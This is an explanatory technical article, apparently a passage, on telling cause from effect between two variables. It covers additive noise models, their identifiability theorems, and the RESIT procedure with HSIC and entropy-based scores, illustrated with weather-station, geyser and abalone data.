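# Telling cause from effect with only two variables: additive noise models, other machine-learning methods and human judgement

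## Two variables, two possible directions: the question and why data alone cannot answer it

Bivariate causal discovery is the problem of deciding, from measurements of two related quantities, which one causes the other. The usual method is to run an experiment that changes one quantity and see whether the other changes too. But experiments are often too expensive, unethical or physically impossible, and much data is observational, meaning it was recorded without intervening. Since the early 2000s, researchers in statistics and machine learning have proposed many methods for inferring the causal direction from observational data alone.

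A common illustration plots 349 German weather stations as dots, with altitude on the horizontal axis and mean annual temperature on the vertical axis. The altitudes run from sea level to 2960 metres, and the dots slope downwards because temperature falls by roughly one degree Celsius for every hundred metres of height. Anyone who knows what the axes stand for knows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, print the plot without labels or units, so the reader has to judge from the dots alone whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The stations are also the first entry in the Tübingen pairs, the standard collection of real cause-effect pairs (data sets of two variables in which one is known to cause the other).

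### What "causes" means here

The definition rests on an imagined intervention. X causes Y if forcing X to take one value rather than another would change the distribution of Y, that is, how often Y takes each of its possible values. In symbols, X causes Y when

P(Y | do(x)) ≠ P(Y | do(x′)) for some pair of values x and x′,

where do(x) stands for setting X to x from outside and leaving everything else alone. The average of Y may change, or only its spread; either is enough.

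For the weather stations the thought experiment is easy. Lift a thermometer by balloon above the same spot and it will show a lower temperature. Heat the spot and its altitude stays where it was. (Mooij and colleagues allow one possible exception, a location inside a hot air balloon.)

Setting a variable's value is different from observing it, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference. Suppose an inspector checks thousands of cars and records whether each has an empty battery and whether it has a broken starter motor. The share of cars with each combination of the two is the joint distribution. The share with an empty battery, whatever the state of the starter, is the marginal distribution of the battery variable. The share with an empty battery among only the cars with a broken starter is a conditional distribution. The inspector can calculate all three from these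 records. If a vandal then broke the starter of every car, the share with an empty battery afterwards would be an interventional distribution, which the inspector could not calculate from the records alone.

Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, make the same distinction between conditioning, which selects part of a population that already exists, and manipulating, which produces a population that may not exist yet. Conditioning on a yearly mean temperature of three degrees selects German weather stations that are mostly on mountains, whereas manipulating the temperature by cooling every station to three degrees would not change their altitudes.

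### Why two variables might be related at all

Two variables are independent when the conditional distribution of one is the same at every value of the other, so knowing X does not help predict Y. Otherwise they are dependent. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because correlation measures only linear trends. If X is distributed symmetrically around zero and Y is the square of X, their correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y.

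When two variables X and Y are dependent, as altitude and temperature are, X may cause Y or Y may cause X. Dependence can also arise from feedback, confounding or selection, and Mooij and colleagues give an example of each. With feedback, each variable affects the other. A warmer globe melts sea ice, and with less ice the sea reflects less sunlight, which warms the globe further. A confounder is a third quantity that influences both variables, and it can make them dependent even if neither affects the other. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, very probably because large countries have more of both. Selection can create a dependence that is absent in the full population. A mechanic sees only cars that fail to start. Among those, cars with a full battery are much more likely to have a broken starter, although battery and starter faults may be unrelated across all cars.

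These explanations can also occur together. In the weather data, latitude is a possible confounder, since Germany's mountains lie in the south, where the climate is otherwise warmer. Latitude alone would therefore make high stations warmer than low ones. High stations are actually colder, which suggests that the direct influence of altitude outweighs that of latitude. Spirtes and Zhang add a source of dependence that involves no causal process. For example, a country's yearly output moves with its January output because yearly output includes January's by definition.

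Most methods for two variables require the user to assume that there is no confounder, no selection and no feedback, and that the two variables are dependent. Only two possibilities then remain, X causes Y or Y causes X, and the method has to pick one.

That is a large promise, and it makes the problem different from the one that epidemiologists and economists usually face. They often know which way an influence would have to run and want to know whether it exists or whether a confounder accounts for the whole relation. A method that only chooses between two directions cannot help with that. Give it the figures for storks and births and it will name one of them as the cause of the other, and both answers are wrong. (Detecting a confounder, or declining to answer when one seems likely, takes additional work.)

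### Why methods that look for independence need a third variable

The older approach to learning causes from observational data looks for conditional independences. It searches for pairs of variables that are unrelated once a third is held fixed, or that become related only then. The PC algorithm, named after the first initials of its developers, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works this way.

In the car example, recording a third variable, whether the car starts, makes it possible to find a direction. The states of the battery and the starter are independent across all cars but dependent among cars that do not start. If the battery instead affected whether the car starts, and that in turn affected the starter, the battery and starter would be dependent across all cars but independent among cars that start and among cars that do not. The observed pattern therefore points to arrows from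 both the battery and the starter to whether the car starts, provided that there are no hidden confounders and no influences cancel out exactly.

Even with many variables, this approach often leaves some arrows without a direction. Verma and Pearl proved in 1991 that two causal graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third (cited in Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013, *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*). Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can tell them apart.

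With only X and Y, the graph has a single arrow. No two arrows can meet, so X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. Both imply only that the variables are dependent, and there is no third variable to hold fixed. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, conclude that methods of this type provide no information about purely bivariate data.

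There are two qualifications. First, if each variable is measured at more than one time, there are really more than two variables, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that tests of independence become useful again. Second, the argument assumes that every row of the data is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, argue that real data often violate this assumption. They compare such data to balls drawn from one of two urns, where an unseen coin toss decided which urn, so each ball gives some information about the next. Independences between different rows of such data can distinguish X → Y from Y → X. Most two-variable methods nevertheless assume independent draws, and for those the data alone still cannot distinguish the two directions.

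### Every joint distribution fits both directions

Independence tests use only part of the information in a joint distribution, and the rest might help identify the causal direction. A natural idea is to write the effect as a function of the cause and noise, where the noise stands for all other influences on the effect. If there is no confounder, selection or feedback, the noise should be independent of the cause. Perhaps such a description exists only in the true direction.

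Either variable can always be written as a function of the other and an independent noise term. For temperature as a function of altitude, let E be the fraction of all imaginable stations at the same altitude that are colder than a given station. If a station at 500 metres has a mean temperature of 9 degrees and 70 percent of the stations at that altitude are colder, its E is 0.7. Because E is a rank, its values spread evenly between 0 and 1 at each altitude. Its distribution is therefore the same at every altitude, which means that E is independent of altitude. Altitude and E together also determine the temperature, since it is the value that a fraction E of the stations at that altitude fall below. In symbols, Y = f(X, E), with E independent of X.

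The same argument works with the roles swapped. If E′ is the rank of each station's altitude among stations with the same temperature, then X = g(Y, E′), with E′ independent of Y. The construction works whichever variable is the real cause.

The weather station example generalises to any joint distribution, because a suitable function and an independent noise always exist. As *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (2012) points out, the data therefore cannot favour a direction unless one restricts the functions allowed. Ranks work for continuous quantities but produce ties when a variable has only a few possible values. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) gives a separate construction for that case, with the same outcome. A more powerful learning system does not get around the problem either. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a large neural network on many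 kinds of artificial causal systems so that it could infer causal graphs directly from new data. They begin by stating the impossibility as a theorem, and they treat the network as a way to learn a broad range of assumptions from its training examples, because it still needs some.

The two descriptions do differ in what they predict about interventions. Changing the temperature would shift the altitudes if temperature were the cause, but not if altitude is the cause. Observational data contain no interventions, so this difference never appears in them.

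### A simple model that runs equally well both ways

The backward function g is built out of ranks and may be very odd, so it is reasonable to prefer the direction with the more natural function. Most methods for this problem develop some version of this preference. It does not always help, because the linear model with Gaussian noise, one of the most familiar models in statistics, is just as natural in reverse.

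Let X have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Let E be Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, independent of X, and let

Y = X + E.

Here X is the cause. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2.

Regression fits a line or curve that predicts the average of one variable from the value of another. The residual is the predicted variable's actual value minus the prediction. Regressing Y on X gives a best line with slope 1 and a residual of E, which is independent of X by construction.

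Next regress X on Y, the wrong way round. The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and Y (a measure of how far they vary together, here 1) divided by the variance of Y, so it is 1/2. The slope is not 1, as one would get by simply turning the equation around, because part of the variation in Y is noise and a high Y only partly reflects a high X. The residual is

E′ = X − 0.5Y = 0.5X − 0.5E,

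with variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its covariance with Y is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated. In general that would not make them independent, but for variables that are jointly Gaussian it does. Therefore

X = 0.5Y + E′, with E′ independent of Y.

This is again a straight line with independent Gaussian noise. Comparing the quality of the fit is no use either: the forward line accounts for half of the variance of Y, and the backward line for half of the variance of X. A million more data points would only confirm both equations more exactly. The two models differ only in what happens when somebody intervenes:

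| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that X is 2 | Y has mean 2, variance 1 | Y has mean 2, variance 1 |
| Observe that Y is 2 | X has mean 1, variance 0.5 | X has mean 1, variance 0.5 |
| Set X to 2 | Y has mean 2, variance 1 | Y has mean 0, variance 2 |
| Set Y to 2 | X has mean 0, variance 1 | X has mean 1, variance 0.5 |

Inferring a causal direction from two columns of numbers therefore requires an assumption about how causes produce their effects. The assumption must be restrictive enough that data satisfying it in one direction will not normally satisfy it in the other. When a joint distribution satisfies it in only one direction, the direction is identifiable. Sometimes a small change to the model is enough. Peters and colleagues show that the straight-line model above also works in reverse only if X and the noise are both Gaussian, so if either is non-Gaussian,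 a linear relation has only one possible direction.

How much to assume is a matter of judgement. A model class that is too loose fits both directions, as the ranks did, while one that is too strict may fit neither because the real process lies outside it. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models* (2025) recommends classes that are flexible within limits and don't specify the distribution of the noise. Prakash and colleagues expect real data to violate the usual assumptions to some degree. The additive noise model is a widely used compromise. It allows the effect to be almost any function of the cause, but requires the noise to be independent of the cause and added to that function.

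## What the additive noise assumption says and when it fixes the direction

An additive noise model from X to Y consists of the equation

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X.

The curve f and the distribution of the noise E can have any shape. The model requires only that the noise is added to f(X) and is independent of X, so the noise has the same distribution whatever value X takes. If the weather stations followed such a model, a station one degree warmer than the average for its altitude would be as common among stations at 100 metres as among those at 2000.

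Many real mechanisms break this rule. If X multiplied the noise, for instance, Y would scatter more widely at high X than at low X. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) describes a mild case in measurements of abalone, a shellfish. Age affects shell length, but the variance of the length also depends on age, so the additive model is only approximately right.

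### Why the model usually fails in reverse

A density is a curve that shows how concentrated a variable's values are around each point. Under an additive noise model, the conditional density of Y given X = x is the density of the noise shifted by f(x), so its position can change with x but its shape stays the same. The conditional density of X given Y = y need not keep the same shape as y changes.

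Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with Y = tanh(X) + E, where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and E is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The function tanh is steep around zero and almost flat further out, levelling off at −1 and 1. At every X, the values of Y follow the same bell curve, centred on tanh(X). The distribution of X, however, changes shape with Y. Among points with Y = 0, the values of X lie symmetrically around zero. Among points with Y = 1.5, they peak near 1.1 and have a longer tail on the high side, because tanh is nearly flat there and an X of 2.5 predicts almost the same Y as an X of 2. Any curve that predicts X from Y therefore leaves residuals whose distribution depends on Y.

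### Straight lines with non-Gaussian noise

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) showed in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* that the reversible linear Gaussian model of the previous section is an exception among linear models. Their model, LiNGAM, assumes linear relations, no unobserved confounders and non-Gaussian noise.

Suppose X and E are independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X + E. The best line for predicting X from Y has slope 1/2, as in the Gaussian case. But when Y is 0, X can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, whereas when Y is 1.8, X must lie between 0.8 and 1. The backward residuals cover a range of width 2 when Y is 0 and 0.2 when Y is 1.8, so they depend on Y even though they are uncorrelated with it.

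The general proof is short. If Y = aX + E, the residual of a backward line with slope b is

X − bY = (1 − ab)X − bE.

Both Y and this residual are weighted sums of the same two independent variables, X and E. If none of the weights is zero, two such sums can be independent only when X and E are both Gaussian, a result from the 1950s known as the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

That argument considers only straight lines in both directions. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, point out that when the true relation is linear and non-Gaussian, the average of the cause at each value of the effect generally follows a curve. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a backward curve could leave independent residuals where a line does not. Real relations are also often nonlinear. Of the 99 Tübingen pairs that Schkoda and Drton tested,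 some fitted a linear model, others fitted one only when a confounder was added, and the rest fitted neither.

### The equation that a reversible model must satisfy

Hoyer and colleagues worked out which additive noise models from X to Y also have an additive noise model from Y to X. They assumed that all densities are positive everywhere and that the densities and functions are smooth, with at least three derivatives. Their result uses three functions:

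- ξ(x), the logarithm of the density of the cause X
- ν(e), the logarithm of the density of the noise E
- f(x), the function from cause to effect

Primes stand for derivatives, so f′ is the slope of f and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes.

Suppose a backward model X = g(Y) + Ẽ exists, with Ẽ independent of Y. The logarithm of the joint density is then a function of x − g(y) plus a function of y. Differentiate it twice with respect to x, then separately once with respect to x and once with respect to y. The first result divided by the second is −1/g′(y), which does not involve x. The forward model must give the same ratio, and this leads to

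1/g′(y) = [ξ″ + ν″(f′)² − ν′f″] / (ν″f′),

with ξ and f evaluated at x, and ν at y − f(x). For a backward model to exist, the right-hand side must have the same value at every x.

In the linear Gaussian case of the previous section, ξ″ and ν″ are both −1, f′ is 1 and f″ is 0. The right-hand side is 2 everywhere, so g has slope 1/2, which matches the backward slope found there. For the tanh model at y = 0, the right-hand side is 1.25 when x = 0 and about −0.14 when x = 1. No backward model exists, because its curve would need slopes of both 0.8 and about −6.9 at y = 0.

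If the right-hand side is constant in x, its derivative with respect to x is zero. Writing that out and collecting terms gives the equation in Hoyer and colleagues' theorem:

ξ‴ = Aξ″ + B

A and B depend only on the function and the noise:

A = f″/f′ − f′ν‴/ν″

B = f′f″(ν′ν‴/ν″ − 2ν″) + ν′(f‴ − (f″)²/f′)

The equation must hold for all x and y at which ν″f′ is not zero.

Once f and the noise are given, the equation is a condition on ξ alone, and it determines the third derivative of ξ from the second. The value, slope and curvature of ξ at a single point therefore determine the rest of the curve. This means that at most three numbers are needed to specify a cause distribution that permits a backward model, whereas no finite list of numbers can describe every possible distribution. In this sense, as Peters and colleagues put it, the direction is identifiable for "most distributions" of the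 cause. Often the equation has no solution, because the same ξ has to satisfy it at every y. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, for example, a backward model exists only when f is a straight line.

The theorem concerns exact distributions, but with limited data a nearly reversible model is hard to distinguish from a reversible one. Hoyer and colleagues simulated datasets of 300 points from Y = X + bX³ + E. They could find the direction with Gaussian X and E only when b was far enough from zero, and when b was zero they needed clearly non-Gaussian distributions.

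### The exceptions

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, went through the solutions of this equation and found that every reversible model belongs to one of five classes. (They proved it for a broader model that includes additive noise as a special case.)

Most of the classes involve exponential tails. A density has an exponential tail if, far enough out, it falls by the same proportion with every further step, so its logarithm approaches a sloping straight line. The classes also involve two special types of density. The logarithm of a "linear-exponential" density is a straight line plus an exponential curve, which gives an exponential tail on one side and a far thinner tail on the other. "Generalised mixtures of two exponentials" are a specific family of densities with exponential tails on both sides, which includes the bell-like logistic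 distribution.

| Class | Noise | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Straight line |
| 2 | Linear-exponential | Linear-exponential | Straight line |
| 3 | Linear-exponential | Exponential tail on at least one side, but not linear-exponential | Always rising or always falling, and flattening out at one end |
| 4 | Linear-exponential | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Always rising or always falling, and flattening out at one end |
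| 5 | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Exponential tails on both sides | Always rising or always falling, and flattening out at one end |

Membership of a class is necessary for a backward model but does not guarantee one, since the parameters must also match. Hoyer and colleagues give an example with the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution of the linear-exponential type that hydrologists use for yearly flood peaks. If X and E both have the standard Gumbel distribution and Y = −X + E, then

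X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + Ẽ, with Ẽ independent of Y,

describes the same data exactly. So a straight-line relation with non-Gaussian noise can be reversible after all, once the backward model may be a curve. But the case is delicate. By a condition that Peters and colleagues derive, these two distributions allow a backward model only if the slope is exactly −1. With a slope of −1.1 there is none.

In all five classes, f always rises or always falls. Zhang and Hyvärinen conclude that the direction is always identifiable when f is not injective, meaning that f takes the same value at two different values of x. For example, if Y = X² + E and X can be positive or negative, the points with a large Y have values of X in two clusters, one on each side of zero, while the points with a small Y have only one cluster. An additive noise model from Y to X can't fit this pattern, because it only lets the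 distribution of X shift as Y changes, not split in two.

This result requires smooth functions and densities, noise that can take any value, and a noise density whose logarithm is not linear on any interval. It can fail without such conditions. In a counterexample from Hoyer and colleagues, X falls in one of two separate ranges, f is constant within each range, and the noise is bounded. The data fill two squares, and X and Y are independent inside each square. One can choose the distributions so that swapping X and Y leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and an additive model then fits in both directions even though f is not injective.

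### A case small enough to check by hand

Let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and let Y be X² plus or minus 0.5, with the sign set by a fair coin flip. This gives six equally likely pairs of X and Y. The forward prediction is the average Y for each value of X, and the backward prediction is the average X for each value of Y.

| X | Y | Forward prediction of Y | Forward residual | Backward prediction of X | Backward residual |
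|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The forward residual is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal chance at every X, so it is independent of X. The backward residual is −0.5 or 0.5 when Y is 0.5 and zero otherwise, so it depends on Y. No other backward function would make the residual independent of Y, because X takes two values when Y is 0.5 and only one otherwise, and subtracting a number from X does not change how many values it takes.

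The theorems for continuous variables do not cover this example, because X and Y are discrete. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, proved a counterpart for whole numbers, which applies here after rescaling. When f gives a different result for each X, as it does here, the model is reversible only if no value of Y can occur at more than one X. In the example, 0.5 can, so the model is not reversible. Having very little noise can make the direction harder to find. If the noise were plus or minus 0.25, each Y would correspond to exactly one X, so the backward residual would always be zero and both directions would fit.

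### From a one-way fit to a cause

The results so far start from a known model and establish whether it can be reversed. Someone with real data has to reason from the fit to the cause. If an additive model fits from X to Y and none fits from Y to X, they conclude that X is probably the cause. The theorems alone do not justify this conclusion. They rule out Y causing X through an additive mechanism, but Y might cause X through another kind of mechanism that happens to produce an additive fit from X to Y.

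In the three-value example, one such mechanism first draws Y, taking 0.5 with probability 1/3 and each of the other four values with probability 1/6. It then sets X to 0 if Y is −0.5, to 1 if Y is 1.5, and to 2 if Y is 3.5 or 4.5. If Y is 0.5, it sets X to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The joint distribution is the same as before, but Y is now the cause.

The usual defence appeals to Occam's razor, on the grounds that this second account works only by coincidence. If the rule for setting X stays the same but Y = 0.5 has a chance of 0.4 and each of the other values 0.15, Y takes the higher of its two possible values 57 percent of the time when X is 0 and 43 percent of the time when X is 1. The noise now depends on X, so the additive noise model no longer fits. If X is the cause, no such coincidence is needed, because the chances of 0, 1 and 2 can be anything and Y is still X² plus or minus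 0.5 with independent noise.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, show that the same holds for continuous variables. If Y causes X but an additive model fits from X to Y, then the mechanism, p(x | y), almost determines the distribution of the cause, p(y). Given the mechanism, one needs only the slope of f at one point and the slope of log p(y) at one point to reconstruct p(y) completely. If causes and mechanisms arise independently, knowing one should not reveal so much about the other. Janzing and Steudel compare this dependence to two T-shirts from different companies with the same sophisticated pattern, which nobody would believe the designers had invented independently.

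The inference is more reliable when the distribution of the supposed effect, p(y), is complex, because a match between a simple distribution and the mechanism would mean little. Janzing and Steudel measure this match by how much shorter the description of p(y) becomes once the mechanism is known. If p(y) is complicated, the saving is large. A Gaussian p(y) takes only two numbers to describe, its mean and its variance, and in the linear Gaussian case knowing the mechanism saves nothing.

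Even then, nobody can derive from this how probable the conclusion is. Mooij and colleagues therefore call the principle an empirical assumption. The probability depends on how often real causal relations admit an additive model only in the true direction, compared with how often they admit one only in the wrong direction. Suppose the first figure is 20 percent and the second is 1 percent. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, a one-way fit gives the right answer 20 times out of 21. If the second figure is 10 percent instead, it is right only two times out of three. So the inference can be reliable even if most causal relations are not additive, as long as fits only in the true direction are much more common than fits only in the wrong one.

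There are reasons for caution about how often additive noise occurs and how often a model fits in the wrong direction. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise "a very substantive assumption" among all possible causal relations. It describes the assumption as natural where the variation comes from measuring an otherwise exact relation, and less natural for discrete variables. Janzing and Steudel themselves write that causality in nature is certainly not always additive. Wrong-way fits may also be more common than the theory suggests, because a finite sample can only show that a model fits approximately, and an approximate fit in the wrong direction takes less of a coincidence than an exact one.

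Hoyer and colleagues tried additive models on data from Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone National Park, and the assumption held in one case and failed in another. They first paired the length of each eruption with the wait until the next one. An additive model with the eruption's length as the cause fitted well and the reverse model clearly did not, which agrees with the order of events. They then paired each wait with the length of the eruption that followed it. The wait now came first, but an additive model fitted in neither direction.

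## Running the additive noise test on a data set

Regression is enough to estimate the curve f and the noise in an additive noise model. Under the model, the average of Y at each value of X is f(X) plus a constant, so subtracting that average from Y leaves the noise, shifted by the same constant. Mooij and colleagues point out that, conversely, the data satisfy an additive noise model from X to Y whenever the residuals around the average curve are independent of X. The test therefore has to check only one curve in each direction.

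The procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale X and Y so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, which gives one set of residuals for each direction.
4. Measure how strongly the residuals of Y depend on X, and how strongly the residuals of X depend on Y.
5. If the residuals of Y depend less on X, decide that X causes Y. If the residuals of X depend less on Y, decide that Y causes X.

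Many papers call this RESIT, short for regression with subsequent independence test. The user can choose the regression method and the measure of dependence.

### Testing each direction or comparing the two

Hoyer and colleagues, who introduced the procedure for nonlinear curves, tested each direction separately instead of comparing the two. Their test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence in a sample if the residuals and the input were really independent. A low p-value counts against the model. They obtained these values on real data:

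| Supposed cause and effect | p-value in this direction | p-value in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an Old Faithful eruption, wait until the next one | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Age of an abalone, length of its shell | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude, temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Wait before an Old Faithful eruption, length of that eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The weather stations are a borderline case. Hoyer and colleagues rejected a model in their simulations when its p-value fell below 0.02, and both directions fail by that standard here, but comparing the two p-values still gives the right answer by a wide margin. In the last row, both models fit very badly, but the reverse model fits slightly better, so anyone following step 5 would wrongly conclude that an eruption causes the wait before it.

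*Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) states the usual rule, which is to accept the direction that the test does not reject. If the test rejects both directions and the user still wants a decision, the rule is to choose the direction with the higher p-value.

One reason to compare the two directions' scores, rather than hold each to a fixed threshold, is that the test uses estimated residuals instead of the true ones. Any error in the fitted curve varies with X, so the estimated residuals can depend on X even when the true noise does not, and the usual threshold may be too strict. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for choosing a better one. They avoided the problem by assuming that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction, so only the order of the two scores matters.

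### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Ordinary correlation is useless for step 4, because least-squares regression already removes it. The most common choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, which can detect any kind of dependence. It works with pairs of data points. For points i and j, let

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / ℓ²)

be their similarity in X. It is 1 if the two values are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. This similarity function is the Gaussian kernel, and ℓ is its bandwidth, which sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. Let Lᵢⱼ be the corresponding similarity of the two residuals, with a bandwidth of its own. Then, for N points,

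HSIC = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (N − 1)²,

where K̄ᵢⱼ is Kᵢⱼ minus the average of row i, minus the average of column j, plus the average of the whole table. If X and the residuals are independent, knowing how close two points are in X does not help to predict how close their residuals are, and the sum is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent.

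The six-point example from the previous section, where Y equals X² plus or minus 0.5, is small enough to calculate. We use ℓ = 1 throughout and leave the values unscaled. The forward residuals are independent of X, so their HSIC is exactly 0. For the backward residuals, the sum is 0.209, and dividing by 25 gives an HSIC of 0.0084. The forward score is lower, so we infer that X causes Y.

HSIC is not useful when the bandwidth ℓ is very small or very large. If ℓ is tiny, every point resembles only itself, and in data without repeated values HSIC equals 1/(N − 1) in both directions, whatever the data look like. If ℓ is huge, all points look alike, and HSIC becomes proportional to the squared covariance, which the regression has made zero or nearly zero. With a bandwidth of 10 instead of 1, the backward score in the example drops from 0.0084 to about 0.00000008. In a real sample, chance variation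 would be much larger than a difference of that size.

A common compromise is to set ℓ to the median distance between points. Mooij and colleagues compared this with a fixed bandwidth of 0.5 and found little difference. Choosing the bandwidth from the data may affect the p-value. As a remedy, *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) describes choosing the kernel on one part of the data and running the test on the rest.

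Either HSIC or its p-value can serve as the score. The size of HSIC depends partly on how the two variables are distributed, so the same value may be unusual in one direction but not in the other. A p-value corrects for this. It can be computed by shuffling the residuals many times, which destroys any dependence, and counting how often the shuffled data give an HSIC at least as large as the observed one. With a thousand shuffles, though, this method cannot distinguish a p-value of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻¹⁵, so the two directions may tie. Hoyer and colleagues instead approximated the distribution of HSIC under independence by a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves, which let them report such small p-values. In tests by Mooij and colleagues, HSIC and its p-value performed almost equally well.

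### Scores based on entropy and variance

There is a way to compare the two directions without measuring dependence at all. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. (For a variable spread evenly over an interval, the entropy is the logarithm of the interval's width.) Kpotufe, Sgouritsa and Schölkopf (2013), in *Consistency of Causal Inference under the Additive Noise Model*, study methods of this kind, which rest on a simple identity. Write H for entropy and I for mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. For any curves f and g,

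H(X) + H(Y − f(X)) = H(X, Y) + I(X; Y − f(X))

H(Y) + H(X − g(Y)) = H(X, Y) + I(Y; X − g(Y)).

The entropy of the pair, H(X, Y), is the same in both lines, because shifting Y by an amount that depends only on X does not change it. The residuals therefore depend less on the input in the direction with the smaller sum on the left. Comparing the sums only requires estimating the entropies of single variables, which mostly involves sorting the data and is much faster than comparing all pairs of points.

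A score that is faster to compute replaces each entropy with the logarithm of the variance. This is justified if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, because the variance then determines the entropy.

Both scores are easy to calculate for the earlier example of Y = X + E with X and E spread evenly between −1 and 1. With natural logarithms and unlimited data, the results are:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
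|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the input | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| Entropy of the residuals | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Entropy score (sum) | 1.386 | 1.693 |
| Gaussian score | −2.197 | −2.197 |

The entropy score correctly favours X as the cause, by 0.307. The Gaussian score is tied, as it is for every pair of straight-line fits, because the variance of the input times the variance of the residuals equals Var(X)Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² in both directions. The Gaussian score can therefore distinguish the directions only by the curvature of the relation, not by the shape of the noise. After the rescaling in step 1, both inputs have variance 1, so the score favours the direction in which the regression leaves the smaller residual variance.

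A more elaborate version treats the cause as Gaussian and the effect as a smooth random curve plus Gaussian noise, and picks the direction under which the data are more probable. Mooij and colleagues show that this is close to the Gaussian score plus a penalty for complicated curves. The two gave very similar results in their experiments.

### Fitting the curve

The fitted curve must be neither too flexible nor too stiff. A curve that passes through every point leaves residuals of zero, which are independent of everything, so a wrong direction would pass the test. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the real relation in the residuals. For example, a straight line fitted to Y = X² + E leaves residuals that still follow a parabola in X, so the test would reject the true direction.

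Hoyer and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, which assumes a smooth curve and adjusts the degree of smoothness to the data. Its standard form also assumes Gaussian noise, even though the additive noise test allows noise of any shape. They found this assumption harmless unless there were large outliers, and two other regression methods gave much the same results.

In *Alternative Approaches to Discovering Causality with Additive Noise Models*, Clary and Jensen tried Gaussian processes, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and least squares on real pairs with fewer than 2000 points. They found that the inferred direction was highly sensitive to the regression method, the score and the preprocessing, though their results are preliminary. Mooij and colleagues found that most details of HSIC-based methods mattered little, but they used Gaussian process regression throughout,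 so the two sets of results need not conflict.

The residuals can be tested on the same data used to fit the curve or on separate data. Using separate data protects against overfitting, because a curve that follows its own points too closely will fit new ones badly, but it leaves fewer points for both fitting and testing. *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that using a larger share of the data for the regression improves the fit but can sharply reduce the test's ability to detect dependence. The paper proposes a corrected test that uses the full sample for both steps.

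Kap (2021), in *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, measured the effect of splitting in simulations with 1000 points. Using all the points for both steps gave clearly better results than fitting on 800 and testing on 200, and Kap recommends it unless computing time is short. However, the comparison favours reuse because the test had five times as many points and because Kap fitted the curves by linear regression, which can hardly overfit 800 points. Splitting is more useful with a flexible curve and a small sample. Clary and Jensen tried cross-validation, a compromise in which each tenth of the data gets its residuals from a curve fitted to the other nine tenths, so no point influences the curve used to calculate its own residual.

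### Repeated and rounded values

Real measurements are usually rounded. An abalone's age, for example, is recorded as a whole number of shell rings. Rounding hardly affects HSIC, because a small change in a value changes its similarity to other values only slightly. But it can ruin entropy estimates. Many entropy estimators sort the values and average the logarithms of the gaps between neighbours, and if a value occurs twice, the gap is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

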